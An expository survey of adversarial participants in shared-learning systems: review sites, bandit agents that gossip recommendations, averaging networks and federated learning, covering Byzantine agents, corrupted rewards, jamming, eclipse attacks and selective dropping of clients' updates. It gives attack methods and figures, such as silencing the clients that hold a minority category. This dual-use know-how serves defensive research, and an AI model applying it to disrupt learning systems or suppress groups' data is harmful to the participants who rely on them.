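# Adversarial participants in shared-learning systems: denial of service, injected content and market manipulation

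## How participants learn from one another, and why that can be attacked

In a shared-learning system, people or programs form their judgements partly from what others report, rate, post, order or pay. Examples include review sites, recommender systems, social platforms, financial markets and many computer networks. Economists call this process social learning, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as updating one's beliefs by watching what others do, watching how it turns out for them, or talking to them. An honest participant follows the agreed procedure and reports truthfully, while an adversarial one chooses messages or actions so that the others learn wrongly.

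People learn from one another in everyday decisions such as where to eat. A newcomer to a city could try every restaurant, but most people read reviews first, and there is decent evidence that learning from other diners helps. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, ran a randomized experiment on restaurant customers, some of whom saw a list of the five most popular dishes. Demand for those dishes rose by about 13 to 18 percent on average, while naming some sample dishes had no significant effect. The customers who saw the popularity list also reported a better meal.

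Reviews move money too. Yelp displays a restaurant's average rating after rounding it, so two places with nearly the same average can show different ratings. Using that quirk, *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* found that one extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 percent, with the whole effect falling on independent restaurants and none on chains. That is reason enough for somebody to fake reviews. Google Maps published more than 1 billion reviews in 2025 and blocked or removed over 292 million that broke its rules, according to Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*. (Breaking the rules is a wider category than faking, so the second figure is a ceiling on the fakes that Google caught. It says nothing about the ones that Google missed.)

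### Learning alone

To measure how much listening to others helps a learner, or how much a liar hurts, we need a model of learning. The usual one is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among K options, or "arms". Each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed average that the learner doesn't know and can learn about only by trying the arm. Trying a poor arm gives a lower reward on average than trying the best one, but a learner who settles too early may settle on the wrong arm.

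The cost of all this is called regret: the reward lost, over T choices, compared with always choosing the best arm. Write $\Delta_j$ for the gap between the best arm's average and arm j's, and $N_j(T)$ for the number of times the learner tries arm j. Then

$$R_T = \sum_j \Delta_j \, E[N_j(T)].$$

So keeping regret low means trying each inferior arm as few times as possible, and few tries matter most where the gap is large.

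A simple rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") does this well. The learner tries every arm once. After that, at each time t, the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_j$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the learner tries the arm and creeps up while the learner neglects it, so no arm drops out for good after an unlucky start. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that the regret of UCB1 never exceeds

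$$8\sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_j} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_j \Delta_j .$$

To prove the bound, suppose UCB1 picks an inferior arm j at time t. Then at least one of three things must be true: the best arm's average is too low by more than its bonus, arm j's average is too high by more than its own bonus, or arm j has had so few tries that its bonus still exceeds half the gap $\Delta_j$. The first two happen by chance, and a standard inequality for averages of bounded rewards caps the probability of each at $t^{-4}$, so together they add at most a constant over all rounds. The third is impossible once arm j has had $8\ln T/\Delta_j^2$ tries. Each try adds $\Delta_j$ to the expected regret, which gives the $\ln T/\Delta_j$ in the bound.

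Over ten million choices, an arm with a gap of 0.1 takes up to about 12,900 tries to rule out, which adds about 1,290 to the total regret. An arm with a gap of 0.3 takes about 1,430 tries and adds about 430. The arm with the smaller gap adds more regret because it takes so much longer to tell from the best. As Auer and colleagues recount, Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any strategy must try each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least as fast as $\ln T$. A careless rule can do far worse. For example, if a learner forever spends a fixed share of choices on random arms, its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

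### What pooling adds

With 100 arms, the sum in that bound has 99 terms, and a lone learner incurs the regret from all of them. *Social Learning in Multi Agent Multi Armed Bandits* (2019) considers n agents who each play their own copy of the same bandit and exchange messages. These messages can spread the best arm without spreading the poor ones, so most agents never have to incur regret to discover that a given arm is poor.

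*The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a procedure that later work on adversaries takes as its starting point. The agents divide the arms so that each has a permanent set of about K/n arms, plus two temporary places. With K = 100 and n = 25, each agent has four permanent arms and two temporary ones. Each agent runs a version of UCB1 on its six arms for a while, then asks a randomly chosen agent for a recommendation. The other agent replies with only the name of the arm it has lately played most. If the asking agent doesn't already have that arm, it swaps it in for the less-played of its two temporary arms. Eventually the agent whose permanent set contains the best arm recognises it and recommends it, and the agents who receive the recommendation pass it on through the network.

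From then on each agent is choosing among six arms, five of them inferior, where a lone learner has 99 inferior arms to rule out. If all the gaps are equal, the part of regret that grows with time falls by a factor of about 20. In general the saving is of order n, and Chawla and colleagues also proved that no procedure can improve on that order, even if every agent sees every reward that every other agent receives. (The saving is smaller against the UCB1 bound above. Their proof needs a larger exploration bonus, which raises the 8 in that bound to something over 12, so the guaranteed factor is nearer 13.)

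The drawback is that an agent loses reward on every choice until the best arm reaches it. The wait depends on how long the first agent needs to recognise the best arm and on how fast gossip travels, which is quick where any agent can contact any other and slow where the agents sit in a ring. The wait does not grow with T, so its effect eventually becomes negligible, but that can take a very long time. For 100 arms, 25 agents, a gap of 0.1 and messages at the pace used in most of the paper's simulations, the proof allows for a wait of tens of millions of choices. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about shorter runs. The simulations are better evidence, and in them the gain from cooperation appears early, including in tests with arms built from real film ratings.

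These numbers fit the literature's standard advertising example better than its popular restaurant example, because nobody eats out ten million times. In the advertising example, each server in a group chooses which advertisement to show and shares its results with the others.

Even when all agents are honest, the scheme relies on each one doing its share of the exploring. A selfish agent would rather wait for others to find the good arms. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies such agents when they meet repeatedly and cannot pay one another. It gives a mechanism under which cooperating is each agent's best choice if the others cooperate, with access to shared information as the only incentive. Selfishness therefore seems manageable, at least in this model. But that incentive doesn't work on an agent who wants the others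 to fail and has no use for good information.

### Averages, choices and prices

Besides bandits with messages, two other models of learning from others matter for what follows. In the first, each participant repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they can see. Under mild conditions, a connected network settles on one shared opinion. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) explains that if people start with independent errors around the truth, the errors cancel in a large crowd and the shared opinion is accurate, unless some small group keeps a fixed share of the influence however large the crowd becomes.

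In the second, people infer what others know from what they do. A diner sees a full restaurant next to an empty one, or a trader sees a price rise, and infers that others know something. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when two people in a row have made the same choice, a third may do best to copy them, whatever the third person's own evidence suggests, and everyone after that is in the same position. This is called an information cascade, and it can form on the wrong choice even when the group as a whole has enough evidence to choose correctly.

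Bandit agents can try a recommended arm for themselves, a protection that these other learners often lack. Someone who averages opinions about a distant fact, or buys because the price is rising, may not discover a mistake until much later, if ever.

### The dilemma

Sharing information saves agents work because they can act on each other's reports without checking them first. This also allows false reports to influence what they do. If an agent tested every recommendation as thoroughly as it would when learning alone, sharing would save it no work.

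*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) shows that a single malicious agent can cancel the long-run benefit of communicating in the procedure of Chawla and colleagues, simply by recommending arms at random. Every honest agent keeps receiving its recommendations, so every inferior arm keeps turning up in every honest agent's temporary places, and UCB1 keeps trying it. In the long run, regret climbs back to order $K\log T/\Delta$, the same as for an agent who learns alone, however many honest agents there are. In simulations over shorter periods, malicious agents removed some of the benefit but not all of it. With 100 arms, 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, the undefended procedure performed closer to agents who never communicate than to agents who know from the start whom to ignore.

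The agents lose only the gain from cooperation because they test arms themselves. Where agents merge each other's numbers into their own estimates, a false number directly changes the average. According to Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, most such procedures have no defence, and even a small amount of corruption in the rewards can make their regret grow linearly, which is far worse than learning alone.

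Silence can do the same. Because the agents have divided the arms, most of them start without the best one and depend on another agent to tell them about it. If one of the 25 agents with six arms each never hears from the others, and the best arm is not among its six, it loses at least 0.1 on every choice, or at least a million over ten million choices. It would have done better never to join, since UCB1 run alone on all 100 arms, with every gap equal to 0.1, would lose at most about 128,000.

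Attacks on shared learning fall into three broad types. Denial of service stops honest agents from sending, receiving or using information. Injected content consists of ratings, reviews, posts or actions placed in a system so that other participants, or the system's algorithm, mistake them for honest ones. Market manipulation means trading, placing orders or spreading claims to make a price or an order book mislead the people who read it. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) treats all three as the work of a single worst-case participant, the Byzantine agent, who may send anything to anyone.

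### Resilience as a comparison with learning alone

Resilience means that honest agents still learn well, by a stated measure, while adversarial participants are present. Requiring them to do as well as they would without adversaries is too strict, since some loss is usually unavoidable, and requiring only that they eventually find the best arm is too weak, because a lone agent can do that with UCB1. A more useful measure is whether an honest agent still does better by listening to others than by learning alone. An agent in a bandit problem can always ignore everyone else and run UCB1, so the regret of UCB1 run alone is the baseline. If cooperating under attack leads to more regret than that, the agent should stop listening.

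Zhu and colleagues prove the weakest version of this standard, that each honest agent's regret stays within the bound that Auer and colleagues gave for UCB1 alone. They also prove a stronger version for the honest agents as a group, that their total regret is strictly below the sum of those bounds, provided that each agent has enough neighbours. The improvement is only a constant factor, whereas cooperation without adversaries cuts regret roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Hu and colleagues nearly achieve that proportional reduction with Byzantine agents present, as long as these make up less than half of each honest agent's neighbours and the agents know an upper limit on that share.

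The theorems of Zhu and colleagues only compare guarantees, so a cooperating agent can have a guarantee no worse than that of an agent learning alone and still do worse in practice. In some of their simulations, with connections that changed at random from one moment to the next, the cooperating agents had higher regret than agents learning alone.

How well a participant can learn alone, the baseline for judging cooperation, also depends on the setting. A server that will make millions of choices learns well alone, so cooperation helps it only if the shared information is fairly clean. For a visitor with three evenings in an unfamiliar city, learning alone is close to guessing, and even badly polluted reviews may be more useful. The comparison is harder to make in a market, because a trader who ignores the information a price seems to contain still has to trade at that price.

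## Who counts as an adversarial participant

Whether an agent gains by listening to others depends on who they are, so every proof of resilience assumes something about the other participants. Suppose one server in an advertising group keeps reporting to the others that a poor advertisement attracts many clicks. Its click counter may be broken, or its software may be repeating last month's figure. Its owner may want to keep the good advertisement for themselves or make the whole group fail. The other servers receive the same false number in each case, but what they should expect from that server in future depends on the cause.

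### From broken to Byzantine

A faulty participant goes wrong by accident. For Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, a faulty agent knows nothing about the layout or state of the network and takes no account of other faults. Its errors have no target, and two faulty agents support each other's errors only by coincidence. (Two servers running the same buggy software fit this definition badly, since they would make the same error.)

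A stubborn participant always reports the same value, whatever it hears from others, which can do a lot of damage where agents learn by averaging opinions. Suppose three agents each adopt the average of all three opinions in every round, except that one of them never moves from 0.1. The two honest agents start at 0.6, drop to 0.43 and then 0.32, and are within 0.01 of the stubborn agent after ten rounds. With 99 honest agents, getting that close takes nearly 400 rounds, but they still converge to 0.1. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove more generally that one agent who holds a constant value can steer an averaging network to any opinion.

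Selfish participants try to maximise their own reward. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, study radio users who repeatedly choose among channels without a coordinator. If two users pick the same channel at once, neither gets through. A selfish user may send the others false statistics to keep them off the best channel, but harming them is not the goal. Jammers try to ruin other users' reception, even if their own suffers badly. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) also describes an intermediate type, competitive players, who maximise the difference between their own reward and the other player's.

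A participant is strategic if they work out how others will respond to a message before choosing it, whatever their motive. Saboteurs and profiteers can both be strategic, while a diner who reads reviews but never bothers to write one is selfish without being strategic.

Researchers often use "malicious" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where it means wanting to do harm. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, define a malicious agent as one that departs from the agreed rule at least once, in any way, but tells all its neighbours the same thing. A Byzantine agent can also tell different neighbours different things. *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements* (2018) makes the same distinction and adds that every malicious agent is Byzantine but not the reverse. Pasqualetti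 and colleagues, however, treat "malicious" and "Byzantine" as synonyms, and Vial and colleagues call an agent malicious if it may recommend arbitrary arms, for whatever reason. Anyone comparing theorems from different papers has to check what "malicious" means in each.

A Byzantine agent has no particular motive and can behave in any way, including like a faulty, stubborn, selfish or honest agent. A guarantee against f Byzantine agents therefore also covers any mixture of f participants of these kinds.

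### The Byzantine assumption in full

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied how computer systems can survive components that malfunction and send conflicting information to different parts of the system. They described the problem in terms of generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. They showed that with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

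A traitor who can send conflicting messages can split the loyal participants, as an example with three generals shows. A commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first lieutenant hears "attack", but the second reports having heard "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. Because the commander may be loyal, and a loyal commander must be obeyed, the first lieutenant attacks. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant retreats by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants are split. The commander could not have done this by shouting a single order to both of them.

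Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, set out the rest of the assumption for agents who pool evidence about which of several hypotheses is true. Byzantine agents know the network's layout, the procedure honest agents follow, the honest agents' current estimates, and the content of every message those agents send. They can collude and adapt their plans as they go. Honest agents don't know which agents are Byzantine, and know only an upper limit on how many there are.

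Designers may assume that a review spammer can read every private message on a site, though nobody thinks one can, so that the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) make a related point about testing in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. Showing that a system survives the attacks its designer thought of isn't enough, because participants can invent subtler ones.

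The assumption favours the defender by limiting the number of adversaries, and the strength of that limit depends on what it counts. LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish a limit on adversaries in the whole network from a limit on those in any one agent's neighbourhood. If 100 agents are split into 20 groups of five, with one adversary in each group, and agents hear only the other members of their group, every honest agent has one adversarial neighbour. The neighbourhood limit is then one, although the network contains 20 adversaries. Zhu and colleagues use the neighbourhood limit, which they call f.

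Su and Vaidya suggest that honest agents could learn f from performance statistics gathered over a long time. That is plausible for machines that break down at a steady rate, but much less plausible where one person can open a thousand accounts tomorrow, because past failure rates don't predict that.

### Altered rewards and false messages

Another way to limit an adversary is to cap the total amount of falsification instead of the number of culprits. Hu and colleagues study both kinds of limit. In their budgeted setting, the bandit first generates a reward for every agent and every arm. The adversary sees all of these and may alter them. Each agent then chooses an arm and observes only the altered reward. With V agents, true rewards $r$ and altered rewards $\tilde r$, the corruption budget is

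$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\left|\tilde r_{i,t}(k)-r_{i,t}(k)\right|.$$

Click fraud is one of their motivating examples. Suppose a click is a reward of 1 and no click is a reward of 0. A fake click on an advertisement that would otherwise have had none adds 1 to C, so an adversary limited to a C of 500 can make 500 fake clicks, all on one server or spread over many. Because the formula takes the largest change across arms, altering ten arms for the same agent in the same round adds no more to C than altering one. But an alteration counts toward C even if the agent then chooses an arm that nobody altered.

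Hu and colleagues describe Byzantine agents as acting as if they had an infinite corruption budget. This is right about the amount of corruption, since a Byzantine agent can lie as freely in the last round as in the first, whereas five hundred fake clicks hardly matter over ten million choices. But an adversary with a limited budget corrupts the rewards rather than the advice, which makes it more dangerous in one respect. If a Byzantine agent says that a bad arm is good, an honest agent can find out by trying the arm. If the budgeted adversary has altered the reward itself, trying the arm gives the wrong answer too. Vial and colleagues draw the same distinction between bad advice and corrupted observations. A proof that covers one doesn't automatically cover the other, and Hu and colleagues prove separate theorems for their algorithm, DeMABAR, in the two settings.

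The settings also differ in what honest agents know and whose regret counts. In the budgeted setting, agents know neither C nor the share of their neighbours that the adversary can reach, and every agent's regret counts because all of them are victims. In the Byzantine setting, honest agents know an upper limit on the share of their neighbours that are Byzantine, and only honest agents' regret counts.

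### Honest agents, falsified messages

An adversary may also control no agents and tamper only with the messages between them. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, call this a Byzantine edge attack. Their agents all follow the procedure and learn which action to take in each situation to minimise the average of everyone's costs, but each agent sees only its own costs. The adversary can alter or drop messages on at most F links in each round of communication, and may choose different links each time.

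With Byzantine agents, learning the exact best actions is generally impossible in this problem, because costs are private and a false report can look the same as a true report from an agent with different costs. Under an edge attack, however, every agent reports truthfully, and the true value can still arrive by another route. Lee and Panagou have each agent pass on what it heard from its neighbours, and accept a value only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies arrive, where F is the maximum number of attacked links. An attacked link can corrupt what both its ends receive, so at most 2F agents hold a false value after the first round. Tampering with the relayed messages can add up to F more false copies, for a total of at most 3F, which is too few for the false value to be accepted.

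With enough overlap between neighbourhoods, the agents then learn exactly what they would have learned without the attack. The overlap requirement is demanding, since even F = 2 calls for seven matching copies. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the result to methods that can handle larger problems, where the limit is now F falsified communications per time step across both rounds combined. The edge attack is a reasonable model of a compromised router or a tampered radio link, but not of a paid reviewer, whose message arrives exactly as written.

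### What a threat model has to settle

A threat model has to specify the adversaries' goals, knowledge and entry points, their number and positions in the system, the resources an attack requires, and whether the same identities stay adversarial throughout.

These choices can determine whether there is any danger. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, model agents who choose between two conventions, such as incompatible technologies, and benefit from matching their neighbours. In their main example, matching on the better convention gives 50 percent more benefit. The adversary promotes the worse convention by attaching fake neighbours to some agents. On a large ring, where each agent has two real neighbours, an adversary who doesn't know the layout and can't move the fakes does no lasting harm until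 the fakes reach half of the agents. If the adversary can move them in response to what the agents do, reaching any fixed share of the agents, however small, can reduce the group's benefit to two-thirds of the best possible. When each agent has four real neighbours, neither adversary does any harm.

Four of the models answer the questions as follows.

| | Byzantine agent (Su and Vaidya) | Budgeted adversary (Hu and colleagues) | Edge attack (Lee and Panagou) | Selfish player (Boursier and Perchet) |
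|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any, including to stop others learning | Any | Any | Own reward |
| Knowledge | Everything | All true rewards | No stated limit | Quality of every channel |
| Access point | Own messages | Rewards that agents observe | Messages in transit | Own choice of channel, own signals |
| Number and position | At most f agents | Unknown share of each agent's neighbours | At most F links per round | One player |
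| Cost | None | Total alteration C | None, within the limit | Reward lost by deviating |
| Identities | Fixed, hidden | Hidden | Links can change each round | Players are anonymous |

The adversarial agents in a model need not stay the same. In *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020), the set of adversarial agents can change from one step to the next, as it would if an intruder moved from machine to machine.

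### Hard cases

A missing message can mean that the sender has crashed or that somebody has blocked the link. Su and Vaidya assume that messages always arrive on schedule, so a missing message proves that the sender is faulty, and the receiver fills in a default value. This doesn't work for blocked links, where the sender may be working correctly. Chen, Wen and Li (2025), in *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization*, therefore treat blocked links separately from adversarial agents and have the receiver reuse the last value it received. They warn that if the receiver entered a zero each time instead, the false values could exceed the number of adversaries that the method can tolerate. Failure to reply is also hard to punish, because when one node says that another never answered, a third can't tell which of them to believe. Wrong replies are easier to prove. Aiyer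 and colleagues note that a signed promise to store a file, followed by a signed reply with the wrong contents, is enough to show that the node broke its promise.

A diner who hates chilli and truthfully gives a much-loved Sichuan restaurant two stars can also count as adversarial. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, each arm (here, a restaurant) has the same average reward for everyone, so honest diners' averages differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as visits add up. Under that assumption, a diner whose average stays low after hundreds of visits must be lying. In practice, this honest diner counts as one of the f adversarial participants the guarantee allows. If f is one and the restaurant's rival has also paid for a fake review, the guarantee no longer holds, although only one person lied. The assumption of shared taste causes this problem, but without it a liar could pass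 off any false rating as a matter of taste.

An honest early mistake is easier to classify. Suppose one arm pays off 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. The worse arm will have the better record about one time in four after ten tries of each, and about one time in fifty after 200 tries of each. An agent that recommends the worse arm early on because of such a record has followed the procedure correctly, so it is honest even though its advice is bad. Vial and colleagues take care that such agents aren't distrusted for long, since the group will need their advice later.

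A participant may also tell the truth until others trust it and then start lying. Vial and colleagues call such agents "deceitful" and include them in their guarantee. LeBlanc and colleagues define an agent as malicious if it departs from the rule even once, so this participant was malicious all along, even while everything it said was true. An honest account that somebody hijacks halfway through has the same record. Past honesty therefore cannot prove that an agent is safe, although it may still be good evidence if an agent loses more by building a reputation than it gains by abusing it.

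A less obvious case is an agent who lies about its starting opinion and then follows the averaging rule exactly. LeBlanc and colleagues define misbehaviour as a departure from the update rule, as do Pasqualetti and colleagues, so neither definition covers this agent. Yet a false first report may be all an attacker needs to shift a group's opinion a little. A system that defines misbehaviour by procedure therefore still needs someone to check the information that agents start with.

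### Whether intent matters

Vial and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "malicious" is not quite the right word for a machine that fails by accident, but they keep it to stress that their guarantee covers the worst case. Aiyer and colleagues likewise allow a Byzantine node to deviate for any reason, whether it has broken down or its owner enjoys doing harm. This broad definition seems right for proving a guarantee, because honest agents can't see motives and a proof that covers every possible behaviour doesn't depend on them.

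Motive matters a good deal when choosing a defence because it helps predict behaviour. Agents that fail by accident don't collude, for example, which makes them easier to handle. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that, for almost any choice of averaging weights, identifying k faulty agents takes a network with at least k + 1 separate routes between any two agents. Identifying k agents who may collude takes 2k + 1. When k is three, the requirement rises from four routes to seven.

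Selfishness causes trouble for the count itself. Aiyer and colleagues designed a service in which people back up one another's files, with 500 students in a dormitory as one of the intended groups. Their guarantee allows at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine nodes, or 166 of the 500. If every student would skimp on storage given the chance, calling selfish students Byzantine would put all 500 over the limit. So they assume instead that everyone who isn't Byzantine is selfish, and arrange the rules so that following them pays. A node that answers late has to do extra work, for instance. (Selfish nodes that collude still count as Byzantine.)

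Boursier and Perchet found a case where the defences against jammers and selfish users conflict. Radio users should abandon a jammed channel, but a selfish user can exploit that rule by posing as a jammer on the best channel and using it alone once the others leave. The others should keep transmitting on the channel to remove that incentive, but this wastes their transmissions if the jammer is real. When users can see only whether their own transmissions succeed, they can't tell an occupied channel from a dead one. Boursier and Perchet prove that in this setting no set of strategies can both keep regret growing more slowly than time and leave a selfish user with little to gain.

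When users can check a channel's quality separately from their own success, the proposed algorithm ensures that a user who harms others also loses successful transmissions. Suppose there are three users, the best channel works 90 percent of the time and the third best works 60 percent. To deprive another user of 300 successful transmissions, a user must give up about 200 of its own, apart from a term that grows only with the logarithm of time. That loss should deter anyone who uses the radio to communicate, but a jammer with a large enough budget would accept it.

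## Denial of service: stopping information instead of falsifying it

Denial of service keeps information from getting through or being used. It can do this without falsifying anything, as when an attacker jams a channel. Some authors use the term more loosely. For example, the denial-of-service entry in *Swarm Learning* (2024), a survey of systems whose members train a model together without a central server, describes adversaries sending poisoned updates. Such updates contain false information and call for different defences.

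### How an adversary stops information

Flooding leaves the links intact but sends a node so many messages that it has no time to process the real ones. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) train cars to recognise one form of flooding, in which a vehicle broadcasts safety messages at a very high rate.

Jamming overwhelms a radio link with noise. The jammer has to be near its victims, so blocking people in many places takes many transmitters. Noise may also damage a message without stopping it. *R-SFLLM* (2024) studies jamming that corrupts the numbers that represent words while devices train a language model together over a wireless link. This is close to injecting false content, although the jammer doesn't control what that content will be.

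An adversary who controls a router can be more selective, forwarding most traffic and dropping the rest. A router is harder to take over than a radio channel, but it may carry the messages of many participants.

In an eclipse attack, the adversary takes over all of one node's connections, so the victim receives only the messages that the adversary sends or lets through. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2026) reports that 304 internet addresses were enough to isolate a chosen node on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 95 percent of attempts, shortly after the node restarted. Many eclipse attacks have to wait for such a restart, but *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (2026) describes an earlier attack on another cryptocurrency, Monero, that forces the victim to replace its connections and so can begin at any time and finish within minutes. A partition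 attack splits a network into groups of nodes that cannot reach one another.

Participants can also stop sending information on purpose. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes malicious members who join shared training and then withdraw at a critical stage. An adversary may also get honest agents to block one another without interfering with the network.

### True reports, wrong average

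Messages also go missing when nobody is attacking, and learners cope with random losses fairly well. Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *One More Step Towards Reality*, studied agents who share their bandit rewards over links that each carry a message with probability p. If N agents can all hear one another, the part of the group's regret bound that grows with time is proportional to

$$N(1-p)+p.$$

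With 25 agents, this factor is 1 when every message arrives, 3.4 when one in ten is lost, 13 when half are lost, and 25 when none arrives, which is the same as if the agents learned alone. Random loss can therefore make the agents much slower to find the best arm, but they still find it.

The proof relies on communication being independent of the agents' decisions, and an adversary who chooses which messages to drop can break that independence. Suppose an arm pays off 60 percent of the time, and an agent's neighbours send it 100 reports, 60 of success and 40 of failure. If the adversary drops 30 of the successes, the agent receives 30 successes and 40 failures, and the arm seems to pay off only 43 percent of the time. Another arm that pays off 50 percent of the time then looks better. All 70 reports are true, so the agent has no false report to discard. If 30 reports had been lost at random,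 the average would have stayed near 60 percent.

This adversary has to read the messages, which encryption prevents. But even with encryption, an adversary can still choose which agents to silence, and this can bias learning whenever those agents differ from the rest.

*FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for federated learning, in which many clients (phones, for example) train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their proposed changes, called updates. It uses the statistical distinction between data missing completely at random, data missing for reasons the server can observe (such as a poor rural connection), and data missing because of what they contain (as when people with sensitive data opt out).

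Suppose 80 of 100 phones use a majority language and 20 a minority one. If each phone responds with probability one quarter, about 20 majority phones and 5 minority phones respond, so the minority still makes up a fifth of the sample. If every majority phone responds but only a quarter of the minority phones do, the minority's share falls to 5 in 85, or 6 percent. It would stay at 6 percent even with a million phones. Goetze and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of responding clients grows, training on them minimises $E[L \mid R=1]$ instead of $E[L]$, where $L$ is a client's loss (the model's error on that client's data) and $R = 1$ if the client responds. The two generally differ.

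Their remedy is to weight each response by 1/π, where π is the client's probability of responding. Each minority phone that responds then counts as four, which restores the minority's share to a fifth. In simulations with a simple task, the correction brought accuracy close to what it would have been if every client had responded. However, the server has to estimate π, and Goetze and colleagues can do so only by assuming that people's data influence their willingness to respond solely by affecting how satisfied they are with the system. That is plausible when users opt out, but there is no reason to expect it to hold when an adversary decides who is silenced. If the adversary silences the whole minority, π is zero for all of them and the server has no minority responses to reweight.

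### Dropping the clients that matter

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly how much damage silencing selected clients can do. In one experiment, 60 simulated clients trained a model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Only 15 clients held any examples of the category under attack. In each of 300 rounds, the server picked ten clients at random and averaged their updates into the shared model.

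The adversary first has to find the clients that hold that category. It joins as an ordinary client, so it receives the shared model after every round and can test each version on its own examples. An improvement on the target category suggests that clients in that round hold it, so after enough rounds the adversary ranks clients by the average improvement in the rounds they joined. This works even when encryption hides the individual updates. After 30 rounds, the adversary could name 15 suspects and correctly identify ten on average, compared with about four by guessing. If the traffic is unencrypted, the adversary can score each update directly and identify clients more accurately.

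The attacker then drops every update from the clients it has chosen. Dropping five clients cut accuracy on the target category from 87 percent to 17 percent when traffic was unencrypted, and to 22 percent when it was encrypted. The attack depended on choosing the right clients. In separate, shorter runs, accuracy on the target category was 53 percent with no attack and 54 percent when five random clients were dropped. It fell to 6 percent when the five dropped clients were known to hold data from that category.

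Losing a third of the holders does a surprising amount of harm, given that ten can still contribute. This may be partly because the model forgets a category in rounds when no holder takes part, as Severi and colleagues suggest in another context. About one round in 24 has no holders when all 15 are active, compared with about one in seven when only ten are.

Someone monitoring only the model's overall accuracy would have seen it fall from 96 percent to 91 percent, all because of a 70-point drop in one of 14 equal categories. Severi and colleagues give the example of a government that controls a region's network and wants to keep a minority language out of a word-prediction model. Such a government might not need to observe the whole network. In a test on clothing images, an adversary who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients cut accuracy on the target category by about 44 percent of its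 original value.

To counter the attack, the server uses the adversary's own method to identify the clients that seem to help most with the threatened category, then doubles their chance of selection. Clients whose updates never arrive can't help, so the recovery has to come from clients that have data for the category and that the adversary missed or left alone. Accuracy on the category rose to 96 percent, higher than before the attack, because the category had been under-represented and the extra sampling would have raised accuracy even without an attack. The 96 percent therefore overstates how much of the attack's damage the counter-measure undid.

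Adding five clients who sent poisoned updates reduced accuracy to 0 percent. Clipping, a standard defence that limits the size of any one update, left accuracy at 0 when used alone, and the extra sampling alone raised it only to 3 percent. Using both restored accuracy to 94 percent. This is good evidence that blocked updates and poisoned updates need separate defences, at least in this experiment.

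The defences don't always work so well. In a handwritten-digit recognition task where only nine of 100 clients held the target digit, dropping six of those nine cut accuracy from 92 percent to 25 percent, and extra sampling brought it back up to 76 percent. When the attack also included poisoning, accuracy reached only 30 percent with both defences in place. The server also needs to know which category is under threat and have examples of it, which is difficult if the victims speak a language that nobody at the company reads.

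These results are from 2022 and used small models and simulated clients. Some later work still overlooks attacks that stop updates from arriving. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), for instance, treats poisoned updates as the only way for adversaries to disrupt training. That is too narrow even for the malicious clients it considers, since they could also withdraw.

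### Waiting for the missing client

Severi and colleagues assume that the server goes ahead with whatever updates it receives. If the server waits for missing updates instead, an attacker can delay training. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) jammed clients in a real 5G test network with three devices. When the server waited for every client, rounds with jamming took 243 seconds on average instead of 44, and total training time rose by about 150 percent. Accuracy still ended at about 89 percent with or without the attack, because the missing updates eventually arrived.

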